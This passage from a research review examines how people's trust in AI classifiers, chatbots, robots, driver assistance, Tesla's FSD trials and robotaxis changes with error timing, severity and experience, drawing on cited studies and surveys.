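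A larger experiment found something similar, with qualifications. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people act as a military operator or a social media moderator and watch an AI classify 14 images. The AI made either no errors or one error, which came at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Every error was a false alarm, either serious or minor. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

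Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. Across both kinds of error, trust differed little between people who saw the error on the first image (3.11) and those who saw it on the last (3.01). Part of the reported timing effect comes from people who saw no error. Without them, the effect of timing was barely significant (p = 0.047), and its interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

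The only significant differences between individual groups were in the military setting, where Freel and colleagues list a serious error at the end as worse than minor errors or no errors. They don't list the comparison that would isolate timing, between a serious error on the first image and one on the last. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a serious error at the end does harm, but weaker evidence that the same error does less harm at the beginning.

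Robot studies also give mixed results on whether early or late errors matter more. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Rossi and others in which severe errors reduced trust more at the start than at the end. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that robot research by Desai and others showed early unreliability does more damage. Luebbers and colleagues report that, in work by the same group, slightly more people took over control when reliability dropped in the middle or late in a run, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference between robots and software is therefore unlikely to explain the conflicting findings.

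### The moment of asking

A simple model shows how much depends on when researchers measure trust. Suppose a user's trust runs from 0 to 100. It moves a fifth of the way to 100 after each correct answer and a fifth of the way to 0 after each error. Each new result reduces the weight of older ones, so this user has a pure recency bias. Suppose the user then sees 14 answers, one of which is wrong.

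The same person appears to care mostly about early errors or mostly about late ones, depending on when the researcher measures trust. If the researcher asks only once, after the last of 14 answers, an error on answer 14 lowers trust by 20 points compared with a flawless run. An error on answer 1 lowers it by only about 1 point, because 13 correct answers have followed. If the researcher instead asks after every answer and averages the ratings, the early error lowers the average by about 7 points and the late one by about 1.

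This fits several results. Luebbers and colleagues and Freel and colleagues found recency effects when they asked for a single verdict at the end, before people who had just seen a failure could see the system recover. Nourani and colleagues and Tolmeijer and colleagues found their strongest early-error effects in averages over a session or a week.

The model does not explain two findings. It predicts that users would give the insect classifier a very low score after 21 wrong names in a row, but experts who had just seen such a run gave it more credit than those who had just seen 19 correct names. It also predicts that the effect of an early error will fade, but Kim and colleagues found that it persisted. Some people do hold on to a first impression, at least when errors come in a long unbroken run or when one early error is large.

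Questionnaires may also exaggerate the effect of a single striking failure. *Judging robot ability* reports six studies in which 2,660 people played a competitive game against a robot. It distinguishes explicit impressions, which people state when asked, from implicit ones, which researchers infer indirectly. Isolated odd behaviour by the robot affected explicit impressions, but unexpected behaviour affected implicit impressions only when it was fairly common. After a strong first impression, explicit ratings also changed more in response to signs of competence than incompetence, which is another reason to expect some recovery after a bad start.

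### How bad the error is, and whether users can tell

An error's severity seems to matter more than its position. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that people's judgement of a robot after a series of failures depended mainly on how severe the latest one was. Trust also fell further when a severe failure followed a mild one than when it followed another severe one, perhaps because the mild failure had led people to expect nothing worse. The previous failure had little effect on how intelligent people thought the robot was. Counting errors and noting their positions would miss the effect on trust, since the two sequences can contain the same number of failures in the same places.

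Severity also affects whether users forgive an early error. Some of Freel and colleagues' social media moderators who saw a serious error on the first image said they changed their minds as correct answers followed. One wrote that the system "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Those in the military role were more likely to stay wary. These are written comments, not measured changes in trust, but the entomologist who called the misidentifications scandalous reacted similarly.

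Feedback explains less of the conflict than one might expect, since the Rock–Paper–Scissors players learned the result of every round and still relied less on the algorithm after a bad start. But the order of errors can hardly affect people who cannot recognise them. Participants needed no training to see that the robot arm had delivered nothing, which may be why ordinary people showed an order effect in that study, while only people with some knowledge of entomology showed one in the insect study.

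In a short trial, then, the users who learn most from a system's errors may also be the ones misled by an unlucky start. An accountant trying the invoice reader would spot a wrong tax code on the second entry and might give up on the software. A new assistant would miss the error and carry on, trusting the software too much from the first day. Checking the outputs against a trusted record would help both, but the accountant would also have to continue long enough for the early error to become one result among many.

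### Language models

The experiments from 2020 to 2024 used simulated classifiers, narrow prediction tools and robots. Evidence about language models is newer and less direct. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) studied people who used a chatbot, one version of which gave bad advice, for help with cybersecurity policy. In the pilot study, participants who noticed the chatbot giving wrong directions through Windows menus stayed distrustful in all the remaining tasks. In the main study, trust in the bad chatbot varied with the topic and the quality of each answer, and had no apparent connection with the order of the tasks.

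The difference may again depend on which errors people can recognise. A user finds out within seconds that a menu item doesn't exist, but a poor firewall recommendation can look sensible. Users can also blame the chatbot for their own mistakes. One participant followed correct directions in the wrong application and then distrusted the chatbot completely.

In a much larger experiment, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) isolated the effect of order. They showed 900 people 24 records of past performance, each a row of eight successes and failures. Some records were exact reversals of others, so a streak of successes came early in one and late in the other. Participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the records came from stock market predictions by ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, another from human forecasters, and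 a third from rolls of a die.

People strongly expected a streak to reverse when they thought it came from a die. They reacted differently to streaks attributed to language models and to humans, and their reactions to those two did not detectably differ. The overall number of successes influenced people most when they thought a human had made the predictions, less for the AI, and least for the die. People therefore seem to treat a language model's recent results much as they treat a person's, as a possible sign of skill. Each record showed all eight outcomes, labelled as successes or failures, so participants did not have to notice or remember errors, as they would when using a chatbot themselves.

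## What do drivers learn in their first months with driving assistance?

People who buy a car with driving assistance see it work far more often than participants in an experiment do, over months and on their own roads. Researchers have followed new users from their first drives, mostly with adaptive cruise control, to learn whether this experience gives them an accurate picture of what the system can do.

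### What adaptive cruise control can miss

Adaptive cruise control keeps the car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it when necessary to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead. It doesn't steer. *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors* (Aldugom, Izen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is offered to drivers as a convenience system, not a safety system.

The system's sensors may miss a stopped vehicle or a motorcycle riding away from the centre of the lane, and the system doesn't react to a traffic cone or a tyre lying in the road. On a bend, it can lose track of the car in front and speed up, or detect a car in the next lane and brake for it.

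Some of these limits matter only when several things happen at once. For example, a driver might set the speed to 70 mph and follow a car doing 65. That car then changes lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle ahead. If the sensors don't detect the motorcycle, the system accelerates to 70. A driver who believes the system slows down for anything ahead will wait for it to brake. Many drivers could use the system for months before encountering this situation.

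### Trust levels off within a few hours

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues asked fifteen people who had never used adaptive cruise control to read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and didn't fall afterwards. By the end of the fifth drive, the drivers had covered about 185 km in three and a half hours.

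The rise followed what psychologists call the power law of learning. The distance remaining after *n* drives is the distance remaining after the first drive multiplied by *n*^(−*c*), where a larger *c* means a faster rise. If *c* were 1, half of that first-drive distance would remain after two drives, a fifth after five and a tenth after ten. The fifth drive is only a rough turning point, because the curve never becomes completely flat and a study of fifteen people would probably miss small later rises.

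Drivers can learn little about a system's rare limits in 185 km. By the rule of three, a driver who hasn't met a particular limit in that distance can conclude only that it comes up no more often than about once every 62 km. The evidence is even weaker if the driver takes the same route each time.

These drivers had also read the manual, but the limits they never encountered on the road tended to disappear gradually from their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues measured these models with a questionnaire.

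Whether a driver is wrong to take a warning less seriously depends on what the driver has seen. Suppose the manual warns that the system may not detect stopped cars. If the driver comes up behind several stopped cars and the system brakes for all of them, the driver has some reason to take the warning less seriously. If no stopped car ever appears, the driver has learned that stopped cars are uncommon on this route, but not how the system would respond to one, and should believe the warning as much as before.

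### Correct, incomplete and wrong descriptions

Beggiato and Krems had already studied the effect of advance information in a driving simulator experiment published in 2013. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, covers both studies. In the simulator, 51 people drove 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same adaptive cruise control. Beforehand, a third read a correct description of the system, a third read an idealised one that left out its problems, and the rest read one that added problems the system didn't have.

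With experience, drivers who had read the idealised description discovered the problems it left out, and those who had read about imaginary problems gradually stopped believing in them. By the end, both groups' mental models had moved towards those of the correctly informed drivers.

However, the drivers with the idealised description were unprepared for each problem. Everyone did a visual side task while driving, and the dissertation uses the pace of that task as a sign of how alert people were to trouble. The correctly informed drivers slowed down on the side task in situations the system might not handle. The drivers with the idealised description did so only after a problem had surprised them once. That first surprise is harmless in a simulator, but it could cause a crash on a real road.

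Although the three groups came to believe similar things about the system, their trust in it didn't converge in the same way. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers and among those who had read about imaginary problems, though the second group started lower. It fell from drive to drive among those given the idealised description and had not recovered by the third drive. All three groups had used the same system, so its performance can't explain why their trust moved in opposite directions.

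The dissertation concludes that failures don't reduce trust if drivers know about them in advance. Trust may also have fallen because people who had read that the system would cope, and then saw it fail, lost faith in whoever wrote the description as well as in the system. The fall lasted, whereas Kahr and colleagues found that trust recovered quickly after a legal adviser algorithm made a single mistake. In this study, the drivers covered the same track three times, so the unexpected failures happened more than once.

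Drivers don't always lose trust after a failure. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers' mental models became more accurate after they experienced a system failure, but their trust did not change.

In the simulator study, drivers gradually stopped believing in problems that did not exist, so their beliefs became more accurate. Drivers in the road study, however, lost beliefs that were true. The same process can explain both results if people stop believing warnings that nothing in their experience confirms.

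### Six months with a new car

Beggiato's participants drove routes that the researchers had chosen. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) instead followed owners driving their own cars in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road-safety charity. They recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and analysed the results of 37. The owners took the same test six times over about six months. It had eight questions about what the system does and fifteen about its limits. For the twenty true/false questions, the owners also rated their confidence in each answer.

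The owners knew from the start what the system does, scoring about 90% on those questions throughout. Their average score on questions about its limits rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, or little more than one extra correct answer out of fifteen. This gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but their confidence rose clearly, from 71% to 84% of the maximum.

The study may have started too late to capture the fastest learning. Some owners had been driving their cars for weeks before the first test, and learning among Beggiato's drivers had levelled off after 185 km, which many commuters cover in a few days. If so, the six months of results show how little people learn after that early period.

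Carney and colleagues then used a clustering method to divide the owners into four groups, according to their scores and confidence on the last test:

| Group on the last test | Owners | Final score | Change in score since the first test (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
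| Low score, confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
| Low score, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

About half the owners improved, while the rest ended no better than they began or slightly worse. Carney and colleagues worried most about the twelve owners who scored low but were confident. Their confidence rose almost as much as that of the ten confident high scorers even though their knowledge had not improved, so growing confidence was a poor sign of growing knowledge.

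The real contrast in scores is probably smaller than the table suggests, because people were grouped by their final test score. Someone with a steady 70% chance of getting each of 23 questions right will score more than ten points above or below 70% on roughly a quarter of attempts. The grouping puts people who were lucky that day in the high groups, where they seem to have improved, and people who were unlucky in the low groups, where they seem to have forgotten things. Luck could easily explain the 4-point drop and perhaps the 11-point drop, but it is less likely to explain all of the 25-point rise.

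Scores on the first test did little to predict who would improve. The confident low scorers had started at about 71%, ahead of the less confident high scorers at about 63% (calculated by subtracting the changes from the final scores). Carney and colleagues could not say why some owners learned and others didn't. Other research they review suggests that drivers benefit from encountering situations that challenge their understanding of the system. Drivers in focus groups, for example, said they had learned most from experimenting and from meeting edge cases on the road.

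### Does knowing the limits help in an emergency?

At the end of the six months, Carney and colleagues studied the owners in a driving simulator. Pandemic restrictions kept nine of them away and a technical fault ruled out another, which left 27. The analysis covered three events in which the simulated system did not respond to a hazard: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a vehicle ahead that drifted towards the hard shoulder. Test scores did not predict how soon the owners braked or steered in any of the three events.

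Knowledge may still help, since a study of only 27 drivers could easily have missed a real connection. The researchers also didn't test the owners in the simulator at the start of the six months, so they couldn't tell whether the owners' reactions had improved. And the simulator imitated a Toyota RAV4's system, while the owners had learned on cars of various makes.

Carney and colleagues therefore combined these results with those of an earlier experiment, which had used screening and training to create one group that understood adaptive cruise control well and another that understood it poorly. In the combined data, drivers with higher scores reacted faster in all three events. This is some evidence that knowledge helps, but much of the connection may come from the contrast between those two groups, so it doesn't show that ordinary owners with higher scores react faster than other owners.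 *Reaction to a critical situation* also found that users' mental models, but not their trust, affected how they responded to a failure of the system.

The earlier experiment also gives a rough scale for how much owners learned in six months. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The impact of drivers mental models of advanced vehicle technologies*, the group with a poor understanding answered 66% of questions correctly and the group with a good one 93%. The owners' final average of 75% is about a third of the way between them. The owners reacted more slowly than the well-informed group when the motorcycle appeared, but about as quickly when the vehicle ahead drifted aside.

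### Attention during the first month of Level 2

Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, which gives them something to do. Level 2 assistance also steers, so it matters more whether the driver keeps watching. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

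Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, found that the first ten drivers paid less attention the longer they used Pilot Assist. The researchers saw no such pattern when the drivers used adaptive cruise control alone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), corrected after publication because of errors in coding the video, reports that the drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning.

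That multiple sounds alarming partly because the starting figure was so low. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, later reanalysed these drivers as group A and added two more groups, making 29 drivers in all. With Pilot Assist on, group A had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two. The footage from the last two weeks included only about an hour of Pilot Assist use across all ten drivers in group A, so 6.2% is less than four minutes.

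The same analysis measured how much of the time drivers were handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar on motorways and other limited-access roads:

| Group | Distracted without assistance, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist filmed, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, 16.8% | 5.7%, 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
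| B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, 9.6% | 7.4%, 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, 18.7% | 31.8%, 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. The increase was statistically significant for group B, while the estimate for group A was compatible with anything from a very slight fall to an elevenfold rise in the odds of distraction. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, and this hardly changed. Group C also did more than four fifths of the Pilot Assist driving in the study, so most of the footage shows little change over the month.

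Group C may have gone through the same change, only faster. Its members averaged two hours with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, compared with about ten minutes in group A. By the middle of the first week, some of them may have had more practice than anyone in group A got all month. If so, calendar time would be as poor a measure of experience as the kilometres that Walker and colleagues object to.

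The groups differed in other ways too. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, first making the steering assistance drop out less often and then making the warnings more insistent. Reagan and colleagues recruited group C based on how far people drove on highways. When introduced to the system, groups A and B heard mostly about where it works and its limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Any of these differences could have made group C less attentive, and the study can't separate their effects.

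The cameras recorded how drivers relied on the system but not what they believed about it. A driver who picks up a sandwich may think the car will handle anything, or may have noticed that the road is empty. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review published by the UK government, found that drivers overestimate what these systems can do and pay less attention with Level 2 than when driving manually. Overtrust is therefore a plausible reason for the distraction, but the Volvo trials did not test this or show whether the distraction led to more crashes. Reagan and colleagues think eating or using a phone may be safer with assistance than without, but nobody has shown this.

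Other measures of attention give mixed results. Sanbonmatsu, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) studied new users of Level 2 systems on the road and also found that they became less attentive over time. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* reports that drivers on test drives had a higher mental workload with Level 2 than without it, as measured by a reaction task, perhaps because they were watching the road more closely. People on a test drive with a task to perform may pay more attention than people alone in a borrowed car.

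### What comes up often enough to learn

Drivers quickly learn about things that happen often. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it showed a reminder when it sensed none. Drivers saw these reminders every few miles on average. Over the month, they triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate into serious warnings, because they had learned how long they had to respond. They also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else.

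These drivers had learned how the reminders worked, and some used that knowledge to pay less attention to the road. Newer systems often track the driver's eyes with a camera, which makes this harder. We therefore can't use the Volvo and Tesla results to predict how much attention people will pay in the latest cars, but the results do show how quickly drivers can adapt to whatever a car monitors.

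Drivers encounter the limits of adaptive cruise control far less often than steering-wheel reminders. Suppose a system has five important limits, and a driver who uses it for 500 km a month encounters each one by chance about once every 2,000 km. After one month, the driver will on average have encountered about one of the five. After six months, the average is nearly four, but only 28% of drivers will have encountered them all. Two owners of the same car with the same mileage could easily know about different limits.

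Even this is optimistic, because drivers don't always notice a limit when the situation arises. A careful driver who sees a queue of stopped cars will usually brake early and never find out whether the system would have braked. Drivers who wait to see what happens learn more, but at greater risk. They may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss if they blame the other car or don't realise that the system was on.

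Drivers therefore have to learn about the rarer limits from some other source. Reading the manual once is probably not enough, because drivers tend to forget warnings that their experience doesn't confirm. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits from time to time, and the dissertation suggests doing this on the car's display. The AAA Foundation has also studied deliberately exposing drivers to edge cases, which would let them experience a limit before it surprises them on the road.

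## What do free trials and first rides do to trust in self-driving systems?

The Volvo researchers lent 29 people a car for a month and filmed how they used it. Since 2024, the US car maker Tesla has repeatedly offered its customers a free month of a more extensive system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, but no researchers have observed drivers in the cars during these trials. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets as well as motorways, following a route to the driver's chosen destination. It is still Level 2 driving assistance, so the driver must supervise it.

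Other people first experience self-driving in a robotaxi, which carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. There is more survey evidence about what these passengers believe than about what Tesla's trial users believe. However, a passenger's overtrust is less dangerous during the ride because the passenger has nothing to supervise.

### Tesla's free months

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the early-access programme for FSD Beta, which began in October 2020 and had admitted about 160,000 people by the time the paper was written. Tesla at first chose who could join, picking presidents of owners' clubs and drivers with high safety scores. It emailed them instructions to keep their hands on the wheel and not to become complacent, because the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

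Tesla later dropped this selection. In spring 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a free 30-day trial for every US owner of a capable car and told staff to demonstrate the system to customers collecting new cars. InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* reports that owners could start the trial by tapping a button. Tesla also replaced "Beta" in the system's name with "Supervised". A new owner might therefore first see a demonstration on roads that staff could choose, then try the system for a month on roads they chose themselves.

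Tesla later ran more free trials. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla offers a 30-day free FSD trial once again* describes one later in 2024, after Tesla unveiled its robotaxi, and Teslarati reports another that December. Paying subscribers also got 30 extra days in the December round, so not everyone on a trial was new to the system. The Driven's *Tesla to offer free 30 day FSD Supervisded trial in key markets* (2025) reports that in late November 2025 Tesla offered a free month of version 14 to new and existing owners whose cars had its newer computer, Hardware 4.

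*Tesla's 3-Month Free FSD Offer*, by the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, reports that from February 14, 2026, new buyers could get FSD only by subscribing at $99 a month. A new owner who likes the trial can therefore keep FSD by paying monthly, but can no longer buy it with a single payment of thousands of dollars.

People no longer need to own a Tesla to try FSD; they can rent one, though they may have it for only a few days. On October 28, 2026, the car-sharing marketplace Turo began letting US customers search for Teslas that it had verified as having active FSD. Potter, in *Turo Now Lets You Rent A Tesla With Full Self-Driving*, reports that thousands of these cars were already on the platform and that eligible hosts could get a free month of FSD.

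Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Trial for New Owners*, as posted by April 2026, offers a 30-day trial to anyone who takes delivery of a new car directly from the company. Owners can't transfer the trial, and Tesla may change or end it at any time. Buyers with a referral get three months instead, according to Basenor. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) v14 Trial* is a separate offer for owners in the US, Puerto Rico, Mexico and Canada with software version 14.2 or later.

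New users don't have to do much before they switch the system on. In spring 2024, drivers had to click through a pop-up that repeated the warning that the system may do the wrong thing at the worst time. The eligibility requirements for the two later offers cover the car, its software and where the owner lives, but don't include a lesson or test. Potter's account of the Turo launch mentions no instruction for renters beyond the general rule that drivers must stay attentive. During the drive, Tesla does check attention. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reports that Tesla now uses a camera inside the car to see whether the driver is monitoring the road, while earlier versions of the system required periodic pressure on the steering wheel.

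### How many trial users paid

The best-known figure about the trials comes from the data firm YipitData, which used card payments to follow nearly 3,500 owners who had the free month in spring 2024. Only about 50 had bought FSD or subscribed by May 5. Electrek's *Only 2% of Tesla Full Self-Driving trial users end up buying it* (2024) and other outlets reported this as 2%, although 50 out of 3,500 is about 1.4%.

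Dnistran (2024) later updated *Tesla FSD Trial Convinced Just 2% Of Users To Pay For It* with Musk's response, but the update gives no corrected figure. Musk wrote that the take rate was "much higher than 2%" (quoted in Tesla North, 2024). Dnistran points out that Musk may have meant the share of all owners who have FSD, not the share of trial users who went on to pay. The two claims could then both be right, since someone who bought FSD in 2021 would count as an owner with FSD but not as a trial user who went on to pay.

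If the 3,500 owners were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 1% and 2%, so chance alone is not a big problem. But they may not have been typical of Tesla owners, and the count may have stopped too early. A driver whose 30 days began in the middle of April still had free days left on May 5 and no reason to pay yet. Around the time of the trial, Tesla also cut the purchase price from $12,000 to $8,000 and the subscription from about $200 a month to $99. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the 50 would have paid the lower price without a trial.

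Even an exact purchase rate would be a poor measure of what people believed. At 20 hours of use a month, FSD costs about $5 an hour. Someone could be convinced that it hardly ever makes a mistake and still not want to pay that much for a car they have to watch. One Electrek reader was thankful for the trial but found the system far too expensive for something "you have to monitor at all times". Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, was impressed by the new version but still found driving with it on city streets more stressful than driving without it.

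Some people may also buy FSD because they overestimate what it can do. A driver who thinks they can answer email on the way to work is more likely to find it worth $99 than one who knows they must watch the road. If many buyers think this way, the people who keep FSD after a trial will be more prone to overtrust than those who give it up. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A low purchase rate could equally mean that the trial showed people real faults in the software. InsideEVs collected complaints that drivers posted about the trial, including wheels scuffed by cutting too close to kerbs, harsh braking for no reason and going straight on from a turn-only lane. Drivers who saw such mistakes had good reason to lower their opinion of the system. The 2% purchase rate therefore doesn't show whether drivers ended up overestimating the system's reliability, underestimating it or judging it about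 right.

Researchers could find out which by asking owners before and after the trial how often they expect to have to take over in the next 1,000 miles, then comparing the answers with how often they do. No published study appears to have measured trial users' beliefs, in this or any other way, or counted their crashes. A report of a crash with FSD switched on is evidence about trial users only if it also establishes that the driver was on a trial.

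### What regular users recall

The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who kept using the system. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022. Most had access to FSD Beta as well as Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways, and they had used FSD Beta for eight months on average. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 FSD users. Participants needed at least six months of active use, which excluded anyone on a first trial. People who tried the system for a week and gave up are unlikely to appear in either study. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online owners' communities, and 91% of their interviewees were men.

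Of these 103 drivers, 73 mentioned a lower workload with Autopilot and 33 mentioned less stress, while 22 described relying on it too much. With FSD Beta, 25 mentioned a higher workload and 19 mentioned more stress, because they had to be ready for it to do something unsafe. These figures count only the drivers who raised each subject in conversation, so they don't show how common each experience was. But they suggest that drivers stayed alert with FSD Beta, which often went wrong in front of them, and relaxed over time with Autopilot, which seldom did.

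In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) used the same interviews to study why people switch the systems off. One driver said that when they first turned on FSD Beta, in their own street, the car immediately started to veer into another car. Another said it "tried to kill us a couple times" when they first showed it to friends and family. Both were still users when interviewed, so a bad start doesn't always drive people away, though early-access volunteers were probably more patient than the average owner.

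A single frightening error can stop a driver from using the system for the rest of a free trial. One interviewee's car braked on an open interstate from 80 miles an hour to about 40 for no apparent reason, and the driver then stopped using the automation for a month or so. Someone who reacted like that in the first week of a 30-day trial would not use the system again before the trial ended. The deadline makes this hot stove effect harder to reverse. An owner who is still paying may try the system again after the next software update, as several interviewees did, but a trial user would have to pay $99 or wait for another free month.

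The interviewees also had informal ways of learning what the system could do. One tested each update on the same stretches of road. This is a sensible way to check whether the software has improved there, but it reveals little about other roads. Others turned FSD Beta off in places they didn't know. One driver wouldn't use it in crowded parts of New York City because they "haven't tested it in this environment enough to feel comfortable". Another said they might leave it off for the first few days of a week's visit to a new city.

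That caution applies to the Turo rentals. A traveller who rents a Tesla to try FSD may be new to the system, the car and the roads. Unlike the experienced drivers, who knew which junctions near home caused trouble, a renter doesn't know the local trouble spots and may fly home before learning them. This is an inference from how regular users behave, because Turo's renters have had the option for less than six weeks.

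Supervising the car also keeps drivers from seeing some of what it would have done. Many interviewees took over because they expected a mistake, before the car had made one. One said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." A nervous beginner who takes over twenty times in a week may count twenty failures when the car would have handled most of those situations correctly. Never taking over teaches a beginner more about the system but is riskier.

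The software has changed since 2022. TechSpot describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who estimated in August 2026 that he relied on FSD about 95% of the time. One enthusiast's estimate can't show how reliable the system is. But if visible mistakes have become much rarer, a trial today may feel more like the interviewees' experience of Autopilot than of FSD Beta. Complacency would then be the greater worry, particularly since drivers usually don't cover enough miles in a month to encounter a dangerous failure that occurs once in 10,000 miles.

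### Robotaxi passengers

A company such as Waymo runs cars without human drivers inside a mapped area, so the passenger's only decision about reliance is whether to get in. A passenger who reads a book is using the service as intended, while a driver who reads with FSD on is failing to supervise the car. A ride also gives clearer evidence in one respect, because passengers don't take over, and a takeover makes it hard to know what the car would have done.

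People who have ridden in robotaxis say they trust self-driving cars far more than other people do. In August 2024, the market-research company J.D. Power surveyed 773 people in five US cities with robotaxis and a national sample of 3,000. *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports that 76% of people who had taken a ride were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of those in the same cities who had only seen one and 20% of the general population without the experience. In *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles*, J.D. Power interprets the difference as consumers becoming more confident "after just one ride".

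That interpretation goes too far because the survey compared different people, and those who already trust self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one. Few people ride in them even where the cars are common. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service.

J.D. Power's previous survey, from July 2023, gives an idea of how much self-selection matters. It covered 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, including some who had only seen a robotaxi. *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* reports that 47% of riders gained trust during a ride, 51% kept a level of trust that was already high, and 2% lost trust. J.D. Power describes the riders as adopters of new technology.

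If 51% of the riders in the 2024 survey had also been confident before their first ride, self-selection would account for 31 points of the 56-point gap between riders and the public (51 minus 20), and the ride for the other 25 (76 minus 51). This split is rough because the two surveys asked different questions and the riders in 2023 had to remember how they felt beforehand. Some of those who gained trust may also have been fairly confident already, which would make the ride's share smaller.

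Comparing riders with their neighbours reduces the gap to 42 points but doesn't remove the problem. Confident people in those cities could take a ride and be counted as riders, so the remaining non-riders would tend to be more doubtful. The difference between 34% and 20% also doesn't prove J.D. Power's suggestion that seeing robotaxis on the street builds confidence, since people in San Francisco may already have been keener on new technology.

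In 2023, nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders said they did not think a robotaxi drives any better than a human. Riding may therefore make people more comfortable without changing their opinion of how well the car drives. Riders' opinions could also have improved from "worse than a human" to "about the same" without changing this percentage.

J.D. Power's public description of the 2026 robotaxi survey lists a sixth city, Austin, and more questions about first rides, but includes no results. The latest public figures on riders appear to be from 2024. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports newer figures for the general public. Its index of confidence in self-driving vehicles was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and April 2026. From 2024 to 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%.

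Rides could affect trust even if the index stays flat. If one person in twenty has taken a ride, and each ride raised the chance of being confident by 25 percentage points, the share of confident people in the whole population would rise by just over one point, which a national survey could easily miss.

### The same people before and after

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by measuring the same people twice. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) surveyed 31 drivers just before and just after they first drove a production automated vehicle in real traffic. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and average mistrust, measured on a separate scale, fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The drivers' trust ratings also became more alike, with the standard deviation falling from 1.08 to 0.60. This could mean that the doubtful drivers changed their minds most, or only that high ratings left less room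 to differ.

Trust rose by more than one standard deviation, which is large by the usual standards. The paper reports an effect of 0.887 for the fall in mistrust, but the averages and the test statistic both imply about 0.6. Self-selection can't explain either change, because the study compares each driver with themselves. It may still limit who the result applies to, since people who agree to drive an automated car in traffic are probably more open to it than those who refuse. Some drivers may also have answered more favorably because they were relieved that the drive was over. A follow-up questionnaire a few weeks later would show how much of the gain lasted.

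The result fits the simulator experiments by Kraus and colleagues, in which trust rose during a first drive as long as nothing went wrong. Neither increase shows that drivers' beliefs became more accurate, because that depends on whether they had trusted the car too little or too much beforehand.

Some experiments are designed to build trust, which makes the effect of a first ride harder to judge. Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023), in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, put 48 people in a moving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and measured their trust repeatedly over several rides of about ten minutes. The researchers matched the car's driving style, aggressive or defensive, to each person's preference to make trust as likely as possible to grow. They included awkward situations, such as jaywalking pedestrians and a car backing out of a driveway, but had the car handle them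 all safely. The automated driving was a recording of a researcher's drive.

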